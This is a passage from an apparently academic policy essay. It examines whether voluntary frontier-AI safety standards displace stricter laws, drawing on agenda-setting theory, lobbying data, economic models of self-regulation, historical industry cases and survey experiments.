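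Kingdon describes three streams of activity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis list as problems, policies and politics. The problem stream consists of conditions that people think the government should address. The policy stream contains the solutions that specialists have worked out, and the politics stream includes the public mood and changes of government. The streams move largely independently, but occasionally they come together in a policy window, when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and politicians have a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Most windows close quickly, often before anything has passed.

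Solutions usually come before the problems they end up solving. University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* reproduces a passage in which Kingdon says that people promote solutions partly out of self-interest, for example to keep their jobs or expand their departments. Kingdon borrows a description of organisations as containing "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". Before a policy window opens, specialists circulate papers, give speeches, introduce bills and redraft them in response to criticism. This "softening up" can take years, so it is usually too late to start after a disaster.

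By this account, a detailed AI standard makes legislation more likely, even if it looks like an obstacle to strict law in ordinary years. It contains definitions, test methods and reporting procedures that people have already tried, and some officials and engineers know how to use them. If an AI accident suddenly made Congress willing to act, members could turn the standard into a bill within weeks. Without it, they might argue about what a frontier model is until the chance to pass a law had gone.

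The law that passes may resemble the standard too closely. If the only finished text concerns disclosure, legislators in a hurry may pass a disclosure law and move on before anyone has drafted a licensing system. Even a standard with good tests for dangerous capabilities does little to help legislators decide which agency grants a licence, how a company can appeal, or who pays for the inspectors.

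In the earlier example, the law that passes after a crisis depends heavily on who has a bill ready. Suppose a crisis raises the deciding legislator's ideal from 6 to 8 and also destroys her trust in the voluntary standard, so that the fallback is 0. She would now accept a law of 10, but she would also accept a law of 3, because it is five points from her ideal and doing nothing is eight points away. A crisis therefore strengthens any proposer with a finished bill, including a lenient one. If she still trusted the standard at 4, she would reject the law of 3 but still accept the law of 10, so a credible standard would block the weak law without hurting the strict proposer.

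Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated-equilibrium theory describes how policy changes over longer periods. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, the theory starts from the observation that the same government institutions produce many small adjustments and a significant number of radical changes. This is partly because decision-makers have limited attention. While an issue seems technical, they leave it to a small group of specialists, known as a policy subsystem, who adjust the rules quietly. If the public comes to see the issue differently, other institutions get involved. In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) use the term "subsystem collapse" for changes that let in interests that do not generally support the industry, after which policy can reverse dramatically.

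American nuclear power is one of their main cases. After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and a sympathetic joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. As public doubts about safety grew, critics found other places to raise their objections, including the courts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the joint committee in 1977.

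Specialists in company safety teams, the Frontier Model Forum and technical committees have also largely developed the standards for frontier AI. If the theory applies to these standards, the modest legislation of recent years is a poor guide to what comes next. Strict options could stay off the agenda for a long time, and then one could pass without intermediate steps. Standards would then have displaced stronger regulation, but only temporarily. However, the theory is much better at explaining such breaks afterwards than at predicting when they will happen, and they can take decades to arrive, as with the Atomic Energy Commission, which lasted 28 years.

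## Who decides which AI policies get considered

AI companies wrote many of the early standards for frontier AI, so agenda theory predicts that they also influence which laws legislators consider. Researchers have looked for that influence in interviews, company documents, lobbying records, news reports and public comments. They have found a great deal of industry activity, but much less evidence that a standard prevented a stricter law from passing.

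### Default standards, metrics and approaches

Much of this influence happens in private, so *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with experts who work close to it, in government, universities and non-profit organisations. Most of the experts were American, but four of the 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, were with people at European or British organisations. The three most cited channels of industry influence were agenda-setting (15 interviews), advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings (13), and influence over academics (10).

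The experts used "agenda-setting" broadly, to include, for example, the argument that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. But several worried that companies supply the default standard from which everybody else starts, which is closer to crowding out. Wei and colleagues give two examples, Anthropic's safety framework and the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. An executive at an American think tank thought such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, because such a law would cost them little and force their competitors to do the same.

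Companies can also influence which harms count by choosing how to measure them. One AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, when it is only a tiny part of the problem. The equivalent for frontier AI might be a test of how much a model helps someone make a virus. Legislators who start from that test will probably argue about the right threshold, and may never discuss whether anyone should train a more capable model.

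The third kind of default is the general approach to regulation. Some experts said companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the underlying models. The former staffer added that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. The staffer also thought that technical staff in Congress sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could reflect industry influence, but it could also be because people who understand the technology see practical problems with those rules.

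These findings are experts' perceptions of influence, and the interview method may have increased the number who named agenda-setting. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels, including agenda-setting, and asked which were most relevant. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' side is missing. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had already captured US policy, meaning turned it against the public interest. They mainly worried that this would happen later and lead to weak rules or none. The disclosure laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed are equally consistent with that worry and with the defenders' view of standards as a first draft of the law.

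### How testing can become a reason to wait

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) explains how safety research could steer legislators towards voluntary standards. Its main example is evaluations, the tests that safety frameworks depend on.

Yew and Judge argue that companies defend voluntary frameworks with two claims. The first is that the tests are rigorous, so the public can rely on frameworks built around them. The second is that the science of testing is young, so binding rules would be premature and governments should help develop the science first. The resulting research makes the tests more respectable, which strengthens the first claim and makes voluntary commitments look adequate for longer.

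OpenAI describes its evaluations as "science-backed", but it told the US government in 2023 that the science of AI risk evaluation was "nascent". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about California's SB 1047 in 2024 that the immaturity of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies also pay for some of the research, partly through an AI Safety Fund that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI support.

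Yew and Judge extend the argument to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is one method, in which a model checks outputs against written principles with little human involvement. The European Parliament's archive unit states in its documents that the method "ensures" that the AI follows those principles. Officials who take a training method as proof of compliance may see less need for human oversight. But most of this part of the paper is about other problems, such as the hidden human labour behind AI and the difficulty of deciding who is liable when a company automates its safety checks.

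The paper's account of the companies' incentives is plausible, but Yew and Judge chose their examples rather than sampling documents systematically. They do not identify a legislator who gave up a stricter option because of these arguments. They also say that the safety methods may work. The two claims about testing can both be true, because a test can be good enough to justify extra caution at one company but too crude to write into a statute.

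Testing is still immature, which is a good reason not to write a particular test into law. This is a weaker objection to licensing, since a regulator could update its tests without new legislation, and it hardly applies to strict liability, which does not depend on testing before release. If legislators rejected all three policies because testing is immature, the companies' framing would have led them to rule out more than the argument justifies.

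The paper describes one case in which a company asked for something specific and later got much of it. Google wanted the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law exempts many open-source systems. But others asked for this too, and the exemption may have had causes other than Google's request.

### Lobbying and other activity on record

Researchers can measure the amount of lobbying more easily than its effect. *Generative Influence*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied the US government on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number barely changed from 2020 to 2022, then grew by 168 per cent over the next three years.

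This broad count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI at least once in the year, and it treats data centres and self-driving vehicles as AI issues. According to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, only 30 per cent of these lobbyists work for software and services companies. Many of the others work for industries such as health care, finance and defence, which may have no interest in whether a frontier developer needs a licence.

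Lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Frontier developers' own spending is smaller but growing fast. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

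The industry has put far more money into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that some of these groups, backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, were trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. A legislator who sees a colleague lose an election because of this spending may never introduce a licensing bill, whether or not a safety standard exists. Fear of campaign spending could therefore fully explain why such a bill doesn't appear.

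The number of lobbyists cannot establish Public Citizen's claim that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, because companies also lobby more when they expect new rules. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* notes that a jump in spending in the third quarter of 2026 came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of greater regulation. American disclosure forms name the issues and bills a lobbyist worked on, but they do not have to give the client's position. If a company supported a disclosure bill and opposed a licensing bill, both would appear in its filings as lobbying on AI.

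Some of the demand for industry proposals comes from Congress. A lobbyist for the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Axios that people there "want ideas" about AI in fields such as finance and farming (*How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*, 2026). Companies with a finished standard are well placed to supply those ideas.

News reports cover some activity that disclosure forms miss. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways companies might capture regulation, including lobbying, hiring former officials, and setting standards in consortia that leave out other interested groups. The researchers looked for these tactics in 100 news articles. They took 25 at random from a collection that experts had compiled on regulatory capture, and 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early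 2025.

The researchers found 249 instances. Attempts to influence knowledge and public debate were the largest category, followed by ways of getting round the law. The most common individual tactics included disregarding existing laws (17 per cent of articles) and misinterpreting them (14 per cent). The most common argument accompanying these tactics was that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent). The argument most relevant to crowding out, that voluntary industry-led pledges are preferable to binding rules, was among the rarer ones.

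The coding required a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no tactic in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. The choice of articles also had a large effect on the results, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles and only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The list is therefore more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as a measure of how often companies use them. Birhane and colleagues say their results do not show whether any of the tactics changed regulation.

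### What companies tell regulators in public

Public consultations are an obvious place to look for signs that companies control the information officials receive. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. After removing short comments, near-identical letters and supplementary files, they had 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. They used a language model to extract each comment's citations, then compared groups, controlling for comment length.

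Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation, though more than individuals did. For a comment of typical length, the results imply about four citations from a business and nine or ten from a university, a government body or a civil society group. Businesses also relied mostly on websites, citing research articles 83 per cent less often. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

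However, trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did, and more than three times as many legal sources. The study also measured how much evidence each comment contained but not which policies it supported, so it cannot show whether companies argued against licensing or whether anyone listened. And the agency writes the questions before the comments arrive. If it asks how developers should report their test results, universities may supply most of the evidence, but that evidence will be about reporting rather than alternatives such as licensing.

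Industry did not numerically dominate two other consultations either. California's governor commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after vetoing SB 1047, and its draft drew more than 60 responses. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each provided at least a quarter of them. In an Australian consultation described in *Lost in Translation* (2025), individuals made up 36 per cent of respondents and firms about 24 per cent.

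The content of a few submissions may matter more than these totals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking the government for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation. Such an offer is direct evidence that some companies want a voluntary arrangement to replace a rule. Showing crowding out would also require evidence that the government accepted the offer and would otherwise have imposed the rule.

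### A pause and a licence before the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines an earlier stage, when senators were still discussing what kind of law to write. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. Leach found three recurring ideas in the testimony: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American AI companies serve the national interest. Senators often repeated the executives' claims about benefits with fewer caveats than the executives had used. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, although the study's own list puts only eight of them in that category without qualification.

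At a hearing on 25 July 2023, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, dismissed one strict option, a pause in AI development, by saying "I don't think it's going to happen." The White House had announced the companies' voluntary commitments four days earlier, but he did not argue that they made a pause unnecessary. He blamed the commercial race, which he compared to a gold rush where "there are no rules". He evidently did not think the commitments had solved the problem. The belief that nobody can stop AI, which companies had encouraged, explains his answer better than the commitments do.

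Licensing got further, with help from the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended it at the first hearing in May 2023. That September, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation that included a licensing system. The White House commitments had therefore not kept licensing off the agenda, although Congress did not enact it.

Leach worked alone and studied the hearings as a single body of testimony. Leach did not follow either option into later bills, so the study cannot show whether company frameworks or a lack of votes stopped licensing.

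## Self-regulation as a way to avoid a law

Economists have studied forestalling, in which firms regulate themselves so that legislators do not pass a law. They have studied it in older industries, which have longer records than frontier AI.

In the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), the economist Thomas Lyon explains why an industry might regulate itself to avoid a law. A fight over legislation is expensive for all sides, and the resulting rules are often inflexible. An industry that acts first can choose its own methods, and may convince politicians that the most urgent problems are already solved. Lyon thinks other explanations for voluntary environmental work, such as lower costs and greener customers, play only a modest part. For example, an environmental group worked with Dow Chemical to cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37 per cent, which also saved Dow $5.6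 million a year. The group then contacted 65 other firms, and none agreed to a similar project.

### The smallest offer that prevents a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats citizens who might organise politically like a company that might enter a market. An established firm usually keeps rivals out by making entry less profitable, whereas firms in this model keep citizens out of politics by making them better off.

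Suppose a pollution law would be worth 10 to citizens, and organising to win it would cost them 4. If firms do nothing, citizens organise, get the law and come out 6 ahead. If firms voluntarily provide protection worth 6, citizens are just as well off without organising, so they have no reason to do it. If the protection is worth less than 6, they still seek the law. Suppose also that obeying the law would cost firms 9 and fighting it another 2, while the voluntary measure costs 5.

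| | Citizens | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms do nothing and citizens win the law | 10 − 4 = 6 | −9 − 2 = −11 |
| Firms provide protection worth 6 | 6 | −5 |

The voluntary measure has crowded out a stricter law, but citizens are no worse off, because avoiding the cost of a campaign makes up for the protection they lose. Firms are better off by 6. If firms provided 7, both sides would gain.

Firms offer less when the threat of a law is weaker. If a campaign had only a 60 per cent chance of success, it would be worth 6 on average and still cost 4, so an offer of 2 would be enough. At 40 per cent or below, firms would not need to offer anything. But if citizens were already well organised and a successful campaign would cost them only 1, firms would have to offer 9.

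Maxwell and colleagues tested this part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that rising membership led firms to reduce their releases. The measure is indirect, since places with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors or customers who care more about pollution. The result suggests that firms restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it doesn't show that their restraint stops legislators from passing one.

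*Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron 2014) also models the legislature. The firm regulates itself just enough to reach the edge of the "gridlock interval", the range of existing policies that no new bill can replace. In the earlier voting example, that edge was a standard of 6. The firm can also lobby as a substitute for self-regulation. When activists draw voters' attention to an issue, lobbying becomes more expensive, so the firm lobbies less and regulates itself more.

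### Who loses when citizens stay at home

The claim that citizens are no worse off treats them as a single group that shares the costs and benefits. But a law also protects people who didn't campaign for it. Suppose these people get half the benefit of either measure. They would get 5 from the law and only 3 from the voluntary measure. The campaigners would get 1 from the law, after paying for the campaign, and 3 from the voluntary measure, so they might accept an offer that leaves everyone else worse off than the law would. With frontier AI, most of the world's population has never campaigned.

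Citizens also have to know what a standard does, or they may overrate it, as the legislator in the voting example did. Voluntary schemes rarely provide good information. Thrall's *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* reports that only 13 per cent of schemes run jointly by companies and public bodies have a permanent means of monitoring their members, and only 8 per cent can enforce their rules.

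Firms that keep their promises at first may stop once the threat has faded. A coalition that disbands loses its staff and press contacts. If that raises the cost of organising from 4 to 8, firms can cut their protection from 6 to 2 without provoking a campaign. Lyon is more optimistic in the Cato Institute article, arguing that activists who have not spent their resources can use them later, and may win stricter rules by building on what the industry has done. That is reasonable for a lasting organisation with savings, but less convincing if the main resource was public anger after an accident, which fades.

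### Why an active regulator may wait

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, study how self-regulation, boycotts and public regulation affect each other over time. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

A sensible regulator could keep putting off a rule in the hope that a company will regulate itself. Suppose a company causes harm valued at 4 a year, and each year there is a 50 per cent chance that it will stop by itself. A rule would end the harm immediately but cost 12 to write and enforce. Waiting a year means 4 in harm plus a 50 per cent chance of having to spend the 12 after all, an expected total of 10, so the regulator waits. If the company has not stopped a year later, the calculation is the same and the regulator waits again. There is a one in eight chance that the harm will still be going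 on after three years.

Waiting is the right choice with these numbers. But if a year of harm is really 7, the loss from waiting is 13 and the regulator should act at once. A regulator that underestimates the harm will wait when it should not, which is a particular danger with a new technology.

Egorov and Harstad also find that firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott when no regulator is active, and to forestall public rules when one is. Activists gain at the firms' expense in the first case, and firms gain at the activists' expense in the second. This suggests that a voluntary AI standard is more likely to add protection where no regulator is ready to act, and more likely to displace a rule where one is. The model fits the broad pattern of more self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe, although the two regions differ in many other ways that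 could explain it.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A survey by the American industry's trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, then found that the public trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco companies. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member of the association had to join.

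Members promised to keep improving their record on health, safety and the environment. They had to commit formally to a set of principles and adopt codes of practice. The programme also included a community advisory panel and indicators of environmental performance. A former president of the association called it "the industry's franchise to operate". According to Lyon, its main aims included regaining public trust and preventing excessive government intervention.

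The industry feared a general political backlash, and Lyon does not connect Responsible Care to any particular bill. In 1986, Congress required many plants to report their toxic releases to the public. In 1990, two years after the American association adopted the programme, Congress ordered new federal rules to prevent chemical accidents. The programme therefore did not stop all legislation, but Congress might have gone further without it. There is good evidence that the industry wanted to forestall laws, but only weak evidence that it succeeded.

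The 1986 law also made forestalling regulation more beneficial to the public. The model of Maxwell and colleagues requires that citizens can check whether a company's emissions are falling, and the law made this possible by requiring plants to publish their releases. The industry's own programme could not have guaranteed such checks, because a company could have left the programme.

### Germany's climate declaration

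German industry and the German government made a much more explicit bargain. According to the European Environment Agency's *Germany*, they began discussing a voluntary climate agreement in 1990, but the talks slowed in 1992. In December 1994, with an international climate conference in Berlin approaching, the government threatened two costly measures, a tax on carbon and energy and an ordinance on the use of waste heat. Industry published its declaration in March 1995.

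The declaration promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by "up to" 20 per cent by 2005, compared with 1987. Almost all the targets were for emissions per unit of output, so a full 20 per cent cut would leave total emissions unchanged if output grew by 25 per cent. There were no targets for individual companies, no monitoring and no penalties.

Companies joined mainly to keep the tax and the ordinance from coming into force. Some trade associations hesitated because they feared ending up with both the agreement and the tax. The Federation of German Industries continued to oppose the tax after the declaration. It argued in a joint statement published by its Japanese counterpart, Keidanren (1995), that the damage to production costs would be far out of proportion to the ecological benefits.

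After heavy criticism, industry revised the declaration in 1996. It changed the target from "up to 20 per cent" to 20 per cent, moved the base year to 1990 and accepted an independent institute to verify the results. Twelve associations adopted targets for total emissions or energy use. Even so, the declaration promised little beyond what was already happening. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, found that by 1994 and 1995 industry had already achieved most of the cuts it promised for 2005. Some of these cuts came from closing or modernising factories in the former East Germany, which would have happened without any climate policy.

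The cement industry provides the clearest test because it had published data on its fuel use for decades. It promised to use no more than 2,800 kilojoules of fuel per kilogram of cement by 2005. *Assessing Voluntary Commitments* (Böhringer and Frondel, 2002) estimated the trend from 1974 to 1995, before the declaration could have had much effect, and extended it to 2005. Fuel use had been falling by about 20 kilojoules per kilogram each year. The extended trend gives about 2,780 for 2005, so the industry had promised almost what it was on course to do anyway. A trend line is a crude guide to what would have happened without the declaration, and the other industries did not have enough earlier data for the same test.

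In the terms of the first model, the firms delivered close to nothing and the government still held back the law. Böhringer and Frondel explain that this can happen because companies know much more than officials about which improvements they were already planning, so outsiders find it hard to tell a real effort from business as usual. The government had threatened to use regulation and taxes if industry did little more than it would have done anyway, but that threat is hard to carry out if nobody can measure business as usual. Monitoring after 1996 did not solve the problem, because it recorded what companies achieved and not what they would have achieved without the agreement.

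A new government still introduced an ecological tax on energy in 1999, four years after the declaration. In November 2000, industry raised its target to a 28 per cent cut by 2005. In return, according to the IEA's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*, the government agreed to postpone regulation and to take industry's contribution into account in the tax. At most, then, the declaration delayed the tax and made it lighter for industry.

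The causal claim is better supported here than in the chemical case, because both sides described the exchange. But it is uncertain whether the government would otherwise have passed the tax in 1995. Officials had been negotiating it for years and did not want to burden an industry that was already paying for German reunification. Böhringer and Rutherford write that voluntary agreements also led several other rich countries to suspend their plans for carbon taxes, but any plans that were already unpopular might have been suspended anyway.

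### Nuclear power and aviation

The American nuclear industry also regulated itself after a disaster, but alongside a regulator that already had strong powers. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts. The companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

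The companies promised to submit to these inspections and aim for standards above the legal minimum. They had a selfish reason to police each other, because another accident at the worst-run plant could have destroyed public support for all of them. But they could not use INPO to avoid licensing, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every reactor and continued to do so. INPO may have persuaded the commission not to add some rules, which would be forestalling on a smaller scale.

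The commission that investigated Deepwater Horizon considered a similar body for oil drilling. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that the commission's staff thought an industry institute should audit companies and be able to reward and punish them. They also said the institute would need a strong federal regulator alongside it, and that a lobbying group such as the American Petroleum Institute should not run it. Some commissioners suggested making membership compulsory for firms that wanted to drill in risky areas.

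In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and licenses pilots, and airlines voluntarily give it more safety data than the law requires. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a shared database that held about 12,000 voluntary safety reports from business aviation and more than ten times as many from airlines. Airlines were not offering these reports in place of a pending law. Many of the reports describe mistakes that an inspector would never have seen, so they make public oversight better informed, though not necessarily stricter.

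*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI. It uses regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories, and makes recommendations to national regulators and industry groups. The comparison suggests that competitors can work together to improve safety. It gives much less support for relying on them alone, because airlines and nuclear operators already needed government permission to operate, and American AI companies do not.

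### When self-regulation helps a law to pass

A company that would gain from a law has little reason to forestall it. DuPont was the world's leading producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its profit margins were low. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to halve production by 1999. After new evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. In June 1990, governments tightened the treaty to phase out CFCs by 2000.

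Lyon notes that many people credited DuPont with prompting the stricter treaty. By offering to stop, DuPont had shown governments that a ban was affordable. It was also ahead in making substitutes, so a ban would hurt its competitors more. The stronger scientific evidence could have led to the same treaty without DuPont, but the company did have an incentive to support one. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected large AI companies of a similar motive.

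This incentive is weaker when a whole industry acts together. If every company has adopted the same standard, none gains an advantage from making it compulsory, and politicians have no obvious laggard to regulate. Experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* likewise found that voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict rules most when every company in the industry joined.

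Governments can change companies' incentive to avoid a law through the terms they offer. Germany promised to hold back regulation in return for voluntary cuts, so companies benefited only as long as there was no law. President George W. Bush's administration promised American companies credit for early emissions cuts if Congress later made cuts compulsory. Lyon points out that the credits would be worth something only if a law passed, which gave some companies a reason to want one. He also warns that companies could claim credit for cuts they would have made anyway, which is also why the German targets were so easy to meet. A government could offer AI developers similar terms by letting tests they run now count towards a future licence, provided that outsiders could check the tests.

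INPO's members depended on a public regulator for their licences, but the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning will start without federal oversight. The staff of the Deepwater Horizon commission would probably have asked for a regulator to be set up before the standards body, or at least at the same time.

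## Whether a modest measure weakens support for a strict one

Models of forestalling assume that public support for a strict law falls once firms have begun to regulate themselves. Researchers can test this with survey experiments in which they tell some participants about a modest measure, then ask all participants whether they support a strict one. Most of these experiments concern environmental policy, and their results conflict.

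### When a whole industry acts

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, provides the strongest evidence of crowding out. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental rules, such as a complete ban on neonicotinoids (insecticides that harm bees). The effect was stronger when every company in the industry joined.

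Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, distinguishes the breadth of such a programme (how many firms join) from its depth (how much they commit to do). Kolcava describes Malhotra and colleagues as arguing that even a shallow programme can reduce public support for regulation, as long as the firms act together.

Suppose 100 factories each release 10 tonnes of a pollutant. If all of them cut their releases by a tenth, 900 tonnes remain. If half of them cut by half, 750 tonnes remain. The second programme does more for the environment, but the first could do more to reduce demand for a law, because it leaves no obvious laggard for lawmakers to target.

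This gives companies an incentive to promise little, as long as they all make the same promise. Kolcava describes broad, shallow commitments as the most efficient arrangement for an industry, because they keep competitors on equal terms and protect all of them from political pressure. A frontier AI company that stays out of a voluntary scheme, as xAI had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, may help sustain the case for a law.

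The result for activists is the most worrying for critics of AI standards, because activists would have to organise the campaign for a stricter law. But activists who tell a researcher they want a law less might still campaign for it or sign the same petition.

### Experiments that found little or no crowding out

Later American experiments found little sign of this effect. Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, used the promises of real companies in two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a common label for companies' voluntary efforts in these areas.)

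The first experiment concerned Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and a proposed law that would refund a deposit to people who returned bottles. Only some participants read about the pledges. Some also learned that Coca-Cola supported the law, and others learned that the company opposed it. Both statements were true because the company had taken different positions in different places. The pledges improved people's opinion of the company's morals and credibility, but had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They also did not make Coca-Cola meaningfully better at persuading people for or against it.

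In the second experiment, the researchers tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because people were less likely to have firm views on them and because Malhotra, Monin and Tomz had found their largest effect on that topic. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce neonicotinoid use, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Every version included arguments against regulation, so that participants would feel free to oppose it. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared groups, and by about 5 points when they compared each person's own answers. They considered both increases too small to matter much.

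Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment in which every firm joined, because an industry-wide programme is a stronger test than one company's promise. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and that result was only marginally significant.

The failed replication is a good reason to doubt that industry standards greatly reduce public demand for regulation. It is weaker evidence about activists and officials, because the new participants came from the general public. Kim and colleagues also caution that their experiments provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible when they lobby regulators directly. Direct lobbying may matter more for frontier AI, where few voters follow the details of a bill.

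Researchers in Switzerland have tested the same question around national referendums. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,564 people, about 60 per cent of whom initially supported state intervention in how Swiss companies behave abroad. Information about corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but substantially so only when the voluntary initiative was credible. This fits the earlier voting model, in which a standard displaces a strict law only if the deciding legislator trusts the standard to last.

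The other Swiss experiment, reported in *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), offered participants the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a vote on a climate law. It measured political donations as well as voting intentions, and donations are better evidence than ratings because they cost money. The offer did not reduce support for climate regulation, and a British replication had similar results. The estimates rule out crowding out and suggest a modest increase in support. But the participants took the voluntary step themselves by investing, so the result is less relevant to standards that companies adopt.

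### Two opposing beliefs

Kim and colleagues found two beliefs that could explain why the effects are so small. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think somebody was already fixing the problem, and people who thought so wanted regulation less. But readers also expected Walmart to oppose the rules less, which made regulation seem more feasible, and people who expected less opposition wanted regulation more. In this experiment the second belief slightly outweighed the first. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because the researchers randomised what people read but could not randomise what they believed.

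Companies' actions can also increase support for a law requiring them. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that when companies announced changes such as adopting sustainable forestry or switching to cage-free eggs, public support for making those changes compulsory could rise, depending on people's political orientation. A supermarket that already sells only cage-free eggs has shown that a law requiring them is practical.

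The balance between the two beliefs may therefore depend on how far a proposed law goes beyond what companies already do. When AI companies publish safety frameworks, they show that a law can require such frameworks. This is much weaker evidence that a government could run a licensing system, but it may still give the public the impression that somebody is dealing with the danger. The same standard could then increase support for a disclosure law while reducing support for licensing. The Walmart experiment is some evidence against this, because overall support rose even though the rules it covered included a full ban on the insecticides.

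Kolcava's experiment with 2,112 Swiss adults suggests that the effect also depends on political views. Participants read about supermarkets' efforts to reduce plastic waste, car importers' efforts to sell more electric vehicles, or, in the comparison group, a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Information about the companies' efforts reduced support for government intervention among people on the left and those with strong environmental views. Among people on the right, it raised support slightly, if at all. Like the earlier result for activists, this suggests that voluntary action can reassure even people who favour regulation.

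A third group read the same company claims followed by a magazine-style article accusing the firms of greenwashing (exaggerating how green they were). The accusation lowered people's rating of how well self-regulation worked by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral text. But it did not significantly increase support for compulsory reports or for a law that would drastically reduce the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars.

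### When the government offers something painless

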